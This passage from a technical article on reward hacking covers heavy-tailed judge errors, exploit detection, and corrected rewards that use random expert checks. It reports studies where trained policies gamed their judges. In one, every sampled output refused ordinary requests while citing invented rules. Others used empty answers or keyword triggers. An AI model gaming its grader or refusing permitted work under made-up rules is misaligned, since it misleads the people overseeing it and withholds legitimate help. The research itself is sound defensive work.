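*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such a fit can mislead. Zhou used an automatic classifier to measure the toxicity of text from four open language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and a standard test found nothing wrong with the fits. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot had only 100 scores above its threshold. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 scores above the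 threshold in each condition, or about 31,400 outputs per condition. If each output needed an expert check at $29.50, comparing the tail before and after training would cost about $1.9 million.

A bounded scale caused the other problem. The classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, and fits to them gave ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, which looks extremely heavy, although the fit test rejected three of the four. After Zhou stretched the scale with the logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), the values fell to between −0.18 and 0. Zhou concludes that the heavy tail was an artefact, but this goes too far for a reward, because training uses the raw score. The average raw score was about 0.003 and the maximum was 1, so an extreme output could score over 300 times the average. That is close to what Kwa and colleagues mean by effectively heavy-tailed. A developer should fit the scale that the training algorithm receives,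 and treat any pile-up of scores at the maximum as a finding in itself.

Changing the scale doesn't help when errors are too rare to appear in the sample. Gui and colleagues study the policy that draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They prove that if two judges differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, the average true value of the selected answers differs by at most Nδ times the range of true values. For N = 100 and a flaw confined to the top 1 in 10,000 scores, this bound is 1% of the range. In their simulations using Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom, true value was still rising at N = 512, although these errors are heavy-tailed and it must eventually return to the average. They conclude that no finite pool of answers can certify a judge for a larger pool.

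### Open reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues applied quantile plots and the Hill estimator to two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts that Llama 2 7B-chat had written.

The Pythia scores looked normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores for the model-written texts, where the Hill estimates never levelled off. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier. Their Hill estimates settled at around 0.20 for the highest scores, but an exponential tail can also produce an estimate of that size, as the table shows.

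Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, Kwa and colleagues also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the chat model's texts. It was also absurdly improbable. The chat model would produce it with a log-probability of −1,339.7, or about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts. A policy that produces an output of base probability q a small share α of the time has a KL divergence of about α · ln(α/q). For α = 1%, this gives

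0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats,

for a gain of 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.026 points. (The printed formulas have two sign slips, but the stated results are right.) For the same divergence, the bound for a normal distribution allows a gain of up to 5.2 standard deviations. The running example's exploit, overrated by 100, adds 0.99 points for 0.036 nats.

The comparison suggests ranking the exploits a search finds by their extra score divided by ln(1/q). The best policy under the penalty weights each output by e^(U/β), so an exploit begins to dominate once its extra score exceeds β · ln(1/q). The ratio is therefore the largest β at which the best policy still produces the exploit often. It is 0.0019 for Starling's best input and 10.9 for the exploit overrated by 100.

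These measurements offer only limited reassurance. They cover scores rather than errors, because nobody determined the true value of the texts. As Kwa and colleagues argue, a light-tailed score makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely, but a dangerously wrong answer with an average score has a large error that the scores don't reveal. The model-written texts also came from a chat model that had never been trained against Starling, and a sample of 16,000 texts shows the tail only down to a frequency of about 1 in 16,000. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

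### What policies find when they train against a judge

Training a policy against a judge is a search for high scores among the outputs the policy can produce. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied what such searches find. They had a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, score answers from 0 to 9 and treated its scores as the true values. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. Some judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned in writing first. They then trained three small language models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

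Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges reached the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the gold-standard judge eventually fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Policies trained against reasoning judges also scored well with the gold-standard judge. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs of one such policy and found that all of them used the same trick of refusing an ordinary request, citing an invented rule against it and praising the refusal. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to target the trick did not help. The policy also beat a baseline model in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark that used a different judge, GPT-4.1.

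Ordinary measures of judge quality did not reveal the problem. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.9. A second 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which had not learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, scored 85.1, and policies trained against it soon scored well only with that judge. The two reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but training against them had very different results. Because the gold-standard judge was itself fooled, a developer measuring X cannot simply replace the expert with a stronger model.

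In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a cruder blind spot, which they found when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens of empty preamble, but the judge kept accepting them, even though it was supposed to compare each answer with a reference solution. The researchers then tested a range of judges on five sets of reasoning questions, using ten responses that contained no answer.

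| Judge | Agreement with humans (kappa) | Average share accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. Qwen2.5 72B agreed with humans almost as often as GPT-4o did, but accepted empty responses more than four times as often. Zhao and colleagues retrained the small judge after adding 20,000 empty openings, labelled as wrong, to its 160,000 training examples. None of the additions matched the ten test responses, so the fix also worked on examples of the same kind that were not in the training data. Developers who know about an exploit can fix it with little effort in some cases.

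The rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues shows a more gradual change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, the panel rechecked the newly credited criteria on 300 test prompts. It counted a credit as wrong only when all its members rejected it, so the figures are conservative. Under the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose in both domains, going from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, the share in science stayed between 19% and 28%. Results were similar for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

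The kinds of error hardly changed during training. Among 53,447 wrong credits, 36% went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% to answers where the judge inferred something that was not stated, and 29% to answers that matched the criterion too loosely. These shares were nearly the same for both judges, though the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. A random sample from the base policy would therefore have shown which kinds of error to expect here, but not how often they would occur later. In Liu's experiments, such a sample would probably have missed the decisive exploit, which took hundreds of steps to spread.

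The strong judge did not make up for what the rubric leaves out. In medicine, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same model families preferred the base policy on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a warning signal that needs no second judge. They measured how much more likely the policy is to produce its own rubric-guided answers with the rubric in the prompt than without it. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The signal is a useful cue to start checking, but Moya's two-worlds argument still applies because the signal contains no information about which answers are right.

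### Large and rare, or moderate and common

The rubric errors are moderate and common. The rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per prompt, so one wrong credit typically raises the reward by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The inflated score came from many such errors at once.

By contrast, the empty answers and the invented refusals each earned close to the highest reward available for an output worth little or nothing. They appear to have been rare at first, but the policy later produced them almost all the time. Finding the same trick in all 100 outputs read implies, with 95% confidence, that at least 97% of outputs used it. None of these studies found an error that kept growing, because their scoring scales did not allow it. The evidence for naturally heavy-tailed judge errors is therefore thin, and experiments that deliberately make a reward heavy-tailed show only what would happen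 if such errors existed.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic graders and concluded that an error's frequency matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it. The review includes arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which the damage tracked the trigger's reward advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the grader accepted any answer containing a certain keyword. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy never learned to use it. Gupta and Joshi also report that five of ten training runs against one judge collapsed, although the runs differed only in their random seed, so one clean run is poor evidence that a judge has no exploits.

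The two kinds of error need different defences. If the judge overrates 20% of outputs, a developer who checks 100 at random will find about 20 cases, enough to see what is going wrong and repair the rubric or the judge. If it overrates 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 random checks for a 95% chance of seeing even one. For errors this rare, it makes more sense to search for exploits and to limit the reward any one output can receive.

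An exploit can also move from one group to the other. In the running example, 300 checks under the trained policy have a 95% chance of finding the exploit that the judge overrates by 100. A developer will miss it by sampling only before training, but will probably find it by continuing to sample, after it has begun to spread.

### Forecasting errors that nobody has seen

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, can get past the 1/n limit, but only with an assumption about the tail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to predict how a language model behaves over many more queries than anyone has tested. For each test query, they measured the probability p that the model does something harmful, even if it never did so in the test. They converted p to −ln(−ln p), took the ten highest values, and fitted a straight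 line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each. Extending the line predicts the highest p among many more queries.

When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the misuse settings tested, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

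The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, that the test set is large enough to reach the tail, and that the tail continues along the fitted line. Jones and colleagues tested it over at most three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 5,300 checks to a run of 5.3 million outputs reaches that limit. But reinforcement learning breaks the first assumption, because it is designed to shift the distribution of outputs toward whatever the judge rewards.

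The third assumption can fail without any visible sign. Suppose the ten largest errors in 5,300 checks lie exactly where the Pareto tail 1/t² would put them, from 73 down to 23. A straight line fitted to ln P(X > t) against t matches these ten points well, with an R² of 0.97. Extended to 5.3 million outputs, it predicts a largest error of about 220. A line fitted against ln t instead predicts about 2,300, which is correct. A developer can't tell from the ten points which line to extend, even though the two predictions differ by a factor of ten.

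Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by making the rare event more frequent and then correcting for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a deliberately unsafe version of a model to generate harmful outputs, and weights each by how much less probable it is under the original model. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model itself so that forecasts of its tail risk are accurate.

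For judge errors, the trained policy can serve as the unsafe version. In the running example, 500 samples from the trained policy contain about five exploits overrated by 100, while 500 samples from the base policy would contain 0.05 on average. Each exploit from the trained policy gets a weight of 1/100 to estimate the rate under the base policy. This works only for exploits that the trained policy has found.

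### A procedure

Before training, the developer samples outputs at random from the base policy and has both the judge and the expert score them. Dividing each error by the standard deviation of true value shows whether the largest errors are a few standard deviations or a hundred. A second expert should recheck the ten largest, because the tail estimates depend heavily on them and one mistake by the first expert could look like a heavy tail. The developer then plots ln P(X > t) against both t and ln t, plots the Hill estimates for k from about 5 to a tenth of the sample, and fits ξ at several thresholds. Zhou accepts a fit only if moving the threshold by two percentage points changes ξ by less than 0.05.

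A second sample should contain the outputs with the highest judge scores. Scoring takes little compute, so the developer can score 100,000 outputs and send the top 50 to the expert. If ordinary scores differ by about a point, those 50 will include nearly all of the roughly ten exploits overrated by 100 points. A random sample of 5,300 outputs would include about 0.5 of these exploits on average. Gui and colleagues compare the average true value of the top-scoring answers with the average of all answers, and treat a negative difference as a warning. They found few such failures in real answers from several tasks and reward models, all in code generation. The top-scoring sample should be plotted separately because it is not random and would distort the fits. It also misses bad outputs with ordinary scores.

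During training, the developer repeats both samples with the current policy. *Rubric Dropout* describes a cheap supplement in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 steps. The developer tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge credits and the gap between the two judges' scores. A widening gap is a reason to buy expert checks at once, but a narrow gap doesn't justify skipping them, because both judges may miss the same flaws.

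| Result | What the developer may conclude |
|---|---|
| Hill readings fall steadily as k shrinks, and the plot against t bends downwards | Errors look light-tailed on this policy, down to a frequency of about 1/n |
| Hill readings stay level, and the plot against ln t is straight | A power law fits over the observed range, and a KL penalty may not prevent inflated scores |
| Many errors at the top of the scale | The scale limits their size, so their frequency is the number to track |
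| Top-scoring outputs are worth less than average | Further optimisation against this judge is likely to do harm |
| No error above t in n checks | Fewer than about 3 in n outputs exceed t, with 95% confidence |

These conclusions apply to the policy that produced the sample. A single confirmed exploit, however, shows that the judge can be exploited, and the developer can use the exploit's base probability and extra score to work out how large β would have to be to keep it rare.

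## Building a reward that expert checks correct on average

Finding an exploit does not stop training from rewarding it. The corrected reward lowers the exploit's reward during training. Every output first receives the judge score U. With probability p the expert also checks the output, and the training code then subtracts the error X that the expert found, divided by p:

R = U − (A/p) · X,

where A is 1 if the expert checked the output and 0 if not.

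For any one output, U and X are fixed numbers and only A is random. A equals 1 with probability p, so A/p has a mean of 1, and the mean of R is U − X, which is V. The variance of A is p(1 − p). Dividing A by p divides its variance by p², so

variance of R = X² · (1 − p)/p.

Suppose the running example's exploit, overrated by 100, has a judge score of 100 and a true value of 0.

| Check rate p | Reward if unchecked | Reward if checked | Mean | Standard deviation |
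|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | −900 | 0 | 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | −9,900 | 0 | 995 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | −99,900 | 0 | 3,161 |

The correction scales up ordinary errors in the same way. At a check rate of 1 in 1,000, an output that the judge overrates by half a point loses 500 points if the expert checks it, and one that the judge underrates by half a point gains 500.

Dividing by p makes the mean correct. If the training code instead gave each checked output its true value, the mean reward would be (1 − p)U + pV, or U − pX. At a check rate of 1 in 1,000, the exploit would still receive an average of 99.9 of its 100 undeserved points. A flat penalty for every overrated output could correct the mean for only one size of error.

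Li and colleagues use the same formula in their experiments. In their arithmetic task, a solution that games the test gets a reward of 1.2 but should get 0.2. With a check rate of 28%, a solution that the expert catches would get 1.2 − 1/0.28, or about −2.4. They prove that if the advantage is an output's reward minus its group's average, the expected update is the same as if the expert had checked every output. The expected update depends on the check probability multiplied by the size of the correction, so halving one and doubling the other changes only the noise. The proof fails if the algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does.

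### Training on the true value

Because R has mean V for every single output, it also has the right mean for every policy. If a policy P produces the outputs, the average of R over outputs and random draws equals the average of V under P. In expectation, training with a KL penalty therefore maximises

(average of V) − β · D(P‖Q).

The heavy tail of U no longer affects the average score. Raising the exploit's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 used to add 0.99 to that score for 0.036 nats of drift. If the exploit is worth as much as an ordinary output, the same change now adds nothing to the score but still causes 0.036 nats of drift, so it lowers the penalized objective for any positive β.

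Kwa's theorem still holds, but it now applies to V. If V is light-tailed, a policy close to the base policy cannot have a high average reward. If V is heavy-tailed, such a policy can exist, but its average V is then high too. The best policy under this objective also has an average V at least as high as the base policy's. This is because the base policy has no drift, so its score equals its average V, and any policy that scores at least as high must have at least that average V.

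R has an even heavier tail than U because the training code multiplies some errors by 1/p. A policy cannot exploit this extra tail by collecting the good draws and avoiding the bad ones, because it chooses which outputs to produce but not which of them the expert will check.

A reward equal to V only removes an exploit's advantage over other outputs of the same value. If all the answers in a group are equally worthless, they have the same V, and training does not make the exploit less probable. Li and colleagues therefore also test a target that is as far below the reward for an ordinary failure as the judge's reward is above it. This deliberately sets an exploit's expected reward below V.

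Moya and colleagues correct the policy update rather than the reward. They weight each exploit that an audit finds by one over its audit probability, which gives an unbiased estimate of how changing the policy's parameters would affect the frequency of exploits. They then change the update only in directions that don't affect how fast the judge's acceptance rate grows. On average, their correction reduces exploits as fast as auditing every accepted output would.

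These results hold on average over the random draws, but a training run gets only one set of draws. With 512 outputs per step, as in R1-Zero, and a check rate of 1 in 1,000, the expert checks about one output every two steps. If 1 in 100 outputs is an exploit, the expert catches one about every 195 steps. Over those steps, the policy produces about 1,000 exploits, gaining 100 points for each one that goes unchecked and losing 99,900 for the one that is caught. The gains and losses balance, but the policy may have changed a great deal before the loss arrives. If exploits stay at 1 in 10,000 outputs, the expert will probably catch none in the whole run. Expert checks thus turn the heavy-tail problem into a finite-sample problem, whose severity depends on the number of checks.

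### Why the designer's check rate is enough

The judge score is only one possible starting point. If m is any prediction of an output's true value, then

R = m + (A/p) · (V − m)

also has mean V, and its variance is (V − m)² · (1 − p)/p. With m = U this is the original formula. With m = 0, unchecked outputs get no reward and checked ones get V/p. A developer can also train a model on earlier expert checks to predict V from the judge score, the length of the answer, the topic or a second judge's opinion. If such a model predicts that the exploit is worth 5, and not 100, the standard deviation at a check rate of 1 in 1,000 falls from 3,161 to 158.

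The prediction for an output must not use the expert verdict that will correct it. If the developer fits the model to the current checks and then applies it to the same outputs, its predictions will match those verdicts too closely. The measured errors will then be too small, and the errors on unchecked outputs will stay in the reward.

Statisticians call formulas of this kind "doubly robust". *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) traces them to research on missing data and causal inference. To estimate the effect of a medical treatment, for example, a statistician builds one model of which patients receive it and another of their outcomes, then combines the two. The estimate converges to the right answer if either model is correct.

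In the corrected reward, the check rate replaces the first model and the prediction m replaces the second. Suppose the code divides by p, but the expert actually checks an output with probability π. The mean of R then differs from V by

(m − V) · (1 − π/p).

This is the error in the prediction multiplied by the relative error in the check rate, so it is zero if either error is zero. A developer who draws the checks with a random number generator knows π = p, so the mean is correct however bad the judge is. A better prediction only reduces the noise. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) makes the same point about research that relies on AI-generated labels.

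*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) sets two conditions on the check rate: the researcher must know it, and it must be above zero for every item. The rate may vary with the judge's score, as long as the researcher knows how. Both conditions are easy to break by accident. If experts skip half of the very long answers they receive, the real rate for those answers is p/2 instead of p, and an exploit among them that the judge overrates by 100 is still overrated by 50 on average after correction. If a filter keeps some type of output away from the experts, the rate for that type is zero and its errors are never corrected.

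Double robustness is more useful when nobody controlled the sampling. Xu and colleagues use existing comparisons between pairs of answers that may come from an unknown model. Their method needs either a good model of where the answers came from or a good model of human preferences. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to evaluations whose human raters don't represent the eventual users. Its estimate is valid if either the model that predicts human ratings or the model that reweights the sample is good enough. A developer who draws the checks at random doesn't need either model to be good.

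### When the expert is wrong too

Here, V is the expert's verdict. If the judge overrates an output by 100 points and the expert overrates it by 60, the correction removes 40 points and leaves an error of 60. More expert checks of the same kind will not reduce this error, because the difference between the judge's and the expert's scores does not include errors they share. Moya and colleagues likewise exclude systematic labelling errors from their guarantee.

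Optimisation then favours outputs that the expert overrates. If the expert's overrating is heavy-tailed, Kwa's theorem applies to the expert's verdicts as it did to the judge's scores. The invented refusals that the gold-standard judge overrated in Liu's experiments would have survived any correction that treated that judge's scores as the truth.

The expert's random mistakes do not bias the reward, but dividing by the check rate p magnifies them. If an expert's verdicts scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.3, checking 1 in 1,000 outputs adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3/√0.001, or about 9.5, to every output's reward, even if the judge is perfect.

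Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, point out that correction methods usually treat the audit labels as correct. Their method sends a random share of the audited items to a second, more reliable reviewer. It uses these items to correct the first reviewers' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the automated ones. In tests on synthetic data and on partly simulated data from Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the second reviewer's labels, when the first reviewers' labels were informative.

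The same idea works for rewards. Suppose the first expert's verdict is E, and a senior expert reviews each checked output with probability q and gives verdict V. The training code can then add (V − E)/(pq) to the reward of each output the senior expert reviews. With p = 1/1,000 and q = 1/10, this multiplies any disagreement between the two experts by 10,000. The mean reward then depends only on the senior expert's judgement, but the reward is noisier.

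### From estimating averages to training models

The corrected reward is closely related to prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 to estimate averages and other statistics. Suppose a judge gives 100,000 outputs an average score of 7.2, and experts find that it overrates a random 500 of them by 0.9 on average. The prediction-powered estimate of the average true value is 7.2 − 0.9 = 6.3. Averaging R over a large batch is almost the same calculation, except that it divides the total error found by the experts by the expected number of checks (p times the number of outputs) instead of the actual number.

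*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers moved this idea into training. A later version of prediction-powered inference added a tunable weight on the judge's predictions, so that poor predictions would do less harm. In 2025, Shoham and colleagues applied the formula to the gradient, the direction in which each training step changes the model. Their method, PP-SSL, adjusts the weight during training. PPI-SVRG (2026) connected the approach to an older technique for reducing gradient noise.

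These methods are unbiased, which limits how many expert labels they can save. Frankel and colleagues cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. They also cite a result that adding predictions can be worse than using expert labels alone if the predictions correlate only weakly with the labels.

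### A correction with adjustable strength

ABC-Align gives up unbiasedness in exchange for less noise. At each training step, it uses n examples with human labels and N examples, usually many more, with labels from an automated "teacher", which plays the role of the judge. It calculates three gradients and combines them:

a · (human labels) + (1 − a − b) · (teacher's labels on the same examples) + b · (teacher's labels on the other examples).

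With a = b = 1, this is the prediction-powered correction, which takes the teacher's gradient on the other examples and adds the difference between the human and teacher gradients on the labelled ones. With a = 0 and b = 1, it ignores the human labels.

If B is the size of the teacher's bias, meaning the difference between the average teacher gradient and the average human gradient, the combination has a bias of (1 − a)B. The weight b affects only the noise, because the two teacher gradients have the same average.

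Every unbiased version therefore has a = 1, and Frankel and colleagues prove that its variance is at least S/n, where

S = σ² − C²/σ_f².

Here σ² and σ_f² are the variances of the human and teacher gradients for a single example, and C is their covariance. If the two gradients have a correlation of 0.9, S is 0.19σ². Using the teacher then helps at most as much as collecting about five times as many human labels, however many examples the teacher scores.

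Allowing some bias gets below this floor. If N is very large and b has its best value, the expected squared error of the gradient is

(1 − a)² · B² + a² · S/n,

which is smallest at

a* = B² / (B² + S/n).

If the teacher has no bias, a* is 0 and the human labels get no weight. If the bias is large compared with the noise, a* is close to 1. If B² equals S/n, a* is one half and the squared error is half the unbiased minimum.

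B and S are unknown, so the method estimates them during training. In one experiment, Frankel and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers in which the better one is labelled. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on about 60,000 pairs. They used the dataset's own labels in place of human labels, and created the teacher's labels by flipping a random 10% of the dataset's labels. The table gives the share of new pairs that the trained policy ranked correctly.

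| Method | 5% of pairs with human labels | 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Human and teacher labels pooled | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| PP-SSL | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| ABC-Align | 0.72 | 0.75 |

They also ran GRPO on school mathematics problems, with a reliable answer check for some prompts and a noisy reward model for the rest. The policy trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of new problems when 5% of prompts had reliable rewards, and 75.2% when 30% did. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower.

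In a separate test, ABC-Align trained reward models with teachers that had systematic biases, such as a preference for certain styles. Their accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.78, compared with 0.66 for models trained on human labels alone. The 0.71 came from a teacher that agreed with humans only half the time, no better than chance. That improvement is hard to explain, because with such a teacher the method should fall back on roughly the unbiased correction, and PP-SSL scored only 0.66 with the same teacher. Some of ABC-Align's advantage may therefore have little to do with information from the teacher.

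### Why rare exploits could switch the correction off

The formula for a* suggests that when a judge makes rare, large errors, the method can reduce the weight of the human labels because no exploit appears among the n human-labelled examples and the estimated bias therefore looks small. Frankel and colleagues did not test this case. The following example is inferred from their formulas and simplified to estimating an average reward.

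Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1, the judge's ordinary errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1 output in 100 is an exploit overrated by 100, so the judge's bias is 1 point. With 16 expert labels per step, the best weight is a* = 0.94, so a method given the true B and S would rely almost entirely on the expert. But in 85% of steps, none of the 16 labelled outputs is an exploit.

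In the GRPO version, the method estimates B² by splitting the labelled examples into two halves, measuring the difference between human and teacher in each, and multiplying the two differences. It counts a negative product as zero. Without an exploit, both differences are noise around zero, so the product is negative about half the time and the expert's labels get no weight. If only one half contains an exploit, the other half's difference is still as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one, so in about half of those cases the method discards the expert label that caught the exploit.

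Frankel and colleagues note that setting *a* from the previous step's labels would make the theory exact. This would not solve the problem, because most previous steps contain no labelled exploit, so when the expert does catch one, the correction usually gets a reduced weight.

A constant weight just below 1 does not restore the guarantee either. If training uses the raw rewards, the expected reward for an output is V + (1 − a)X, and multiplying a heavy-tailed error by a positive constant leaves it heavy-tailed. With a = 0.99, an exploit overrated by 10,000 is still overrated by 100 on average. Kwa's theorem therefore still applies for any constant a below 1, although each exploit is overrated by less on average.

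The experiments don't show how serious this would be. The teachers' errors were common, with 5% to 20% of labels flipped in the main tests, and a preference label can't be wrong by an unlimited amount. The GRPO version also normalises rewards within each group, which limits the effect of any single score, and the guarantee for the automatic tuning assumes bounded gradients.

An appendix to *ABC-Align* describes a version that might help. It keeps a running average of the difference between human and teacher gradients over many steps and uses it to subtract the bias that the weight a would leave. An average over 100 steps of 16 labels would include about 16 of the exploits in the example, but only an expected 0.16 at the base policy's rate of 1 in 10,000. The convergence proofs for this version assume that the noise has bounded variance, which the Pareto tail 1/t² violates, and the reported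 experiments don't use this version. A developer who fears rare exploits would be safer keeping a at 1 and finding other ways to reduce the noise.

### What another framework assumes about the judge

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply the full correction in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. Their first method, debiased DPO, calculates the training loss from the AI's preference labels, then subtracts an estimate of the AI's bias. The estimate is the average difference between the loss with AI labels and the loss with human labels on the pairs that have both.

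Their theory assumes that the AI judge and the human rarely disagree about which of two answers is better. The part of the error bound that comes from having only n human labels is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate of disagreement. A 4% disagreement rate therefore shrinks this term as much as having 25 times as many human labels would. The assumption applies to each pair, not just to the average over all pairs, so it largely rules out a judge that is nearly always wrong about one rare type of answer. The theory also assumes bounded rewards.

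Disagreement is not rare in the experiments, but it is random, so it gives a policy no exploit to learn. Xia and colleagues flipped a random 40% of the labels and restored the true label for 20% of the pairs. On a task of writing positive film reviews, they compared each trained policy's reviews with the starting model's. The policy trained on the mixed labels won 83.9% of these comparisons, the one trained with debiased DPO won 93.3%, and one trained entirely on true labels won 96.1%.

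The framework also allows the human-labelled answers to come from a different model than the answers in training. It corrects for this by weighting each human-labelled answer by how many times more probable it is under the model that generates the training answers than under the model that wrote it. Xia and colleagues' second method, which estimates preference probabilities directly, computes these weights for the current policy at every step. An exploit that has gone from 1 in 10,000 outputs to 1 in 100 would get a weight of 100. The theory assumes that these weights stay within fixed limits, and the algorithm clips any that don't.

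Weighting the human-labelled data cannot help if the exploit is missing from it, which may well be the case if the answers came from the base policy. The corrected reward needs no weights because the expert checks the current policy's outputs.

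## Deciding how many checks are enough

The number of checks determines how far the corrected reward differs from its correct average in a single run. In the running example, the trained policy produces an exploit overrated by t points with probability 1/t. Suppose it writes 100,000 outputs and the expert checks 1% of them, or about 1,000. At $29.50 each, the price of a clinician's rubric, these checks cost about $29,500. The exploits inflate the average judge score by about 1 point, whatever the value of t.

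| Overrating t | Exploits in the batch | Exploits the expert checks, on average | Chance that the expert checks none | Effect of one catch on the batch average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | −0.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 37% | −1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 90% | −10 |

When the expert catches an exploit at t = 10,000, the training code divides the error by 1% and subtracts 1,000,000 points from that one output. This lowers the batch average by 10 points, ten times the true inflation. In about 90% of batches the expert catches nothing, and the average stays 1 point too high. In about 9% the expert catches one exploit, and the average ends up 9 points too low. The mean correction is right, at 0.1 catches per batch × 10 points = 1 point, but the correction in any single batch is almost always wrong. At t = 100, the correction is between 0.4 and 1.6 points in 96% of batches.

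With n checks, the chance of missing every exploit is about e^(−n/t). For the same 100,000 outputs, this chance changes with the check rate as follows.

| Check rate | Checks n | Miss all at t = 100 | Miss all at t = 1,000 | Miss all at t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
| 10% | 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

An exploit that is ten times as large but inflates the average by the same amount therefore needs ten times as many checks. Only checks on roughly the current policy count towards n. A run like R1-Zero's takes about 195 steps to produce 100,000 outputs.

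### What a clean sample rules out

If n checks find no exploits, the 95% upper limit on the frequency of exploits is about 3/n. This is because, when exploits have frequency q, the chance that n checks find none is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−nq), which falls to 5% when nq equals ln 20, or just under 3. Statisticians call the 3/n limit the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. They give it for n above 30. At n = 30, the rule gives a limit of 10%, close to the exact 9.5%.

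After 1,000 clean checks, exploits could still make up as much as 0.3% of outputs, or 300 in the batch of 100,000. The policy with 100 exploits, each overrated by 1,000, and the policy with 10 exploits, each overrated by 10,000, are both well under that limit.

The limit rises slowly with the confidence level, from 3/n at 95% to 4.6/n at 99% and 6.9/n at 99.9%. A developer who repeats the test at 20 points in training, and wants all 20 limits to hold with 95% confidence, can use a limit of 6/n for each test. If the expert finds one exploit, the 95% limit for a single test rises to 4.7/n, and if the expert finds two, it rises to 6.3/n.

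To convert a frequency into points, the developer needs to know the largest possible error. If no error exceeds B, a clean sample limits the inflation from exploits to about 3B/n. With 1,000 checks, that is 0.03 points for B = 10 and 30 points for B = 10,000. The first limit is good enough for most purposes, but the second is useless because the true inflation in the running example is only 1. Ordinary errors add to the inflation from exploits, but the same checks measure them well. If their standard deviation is 0.5, 1,000 checks estimate their average to within about 0.03.

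The number of checks to buy depends on what they are for.

| Purpose | Checks | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 10,000 |
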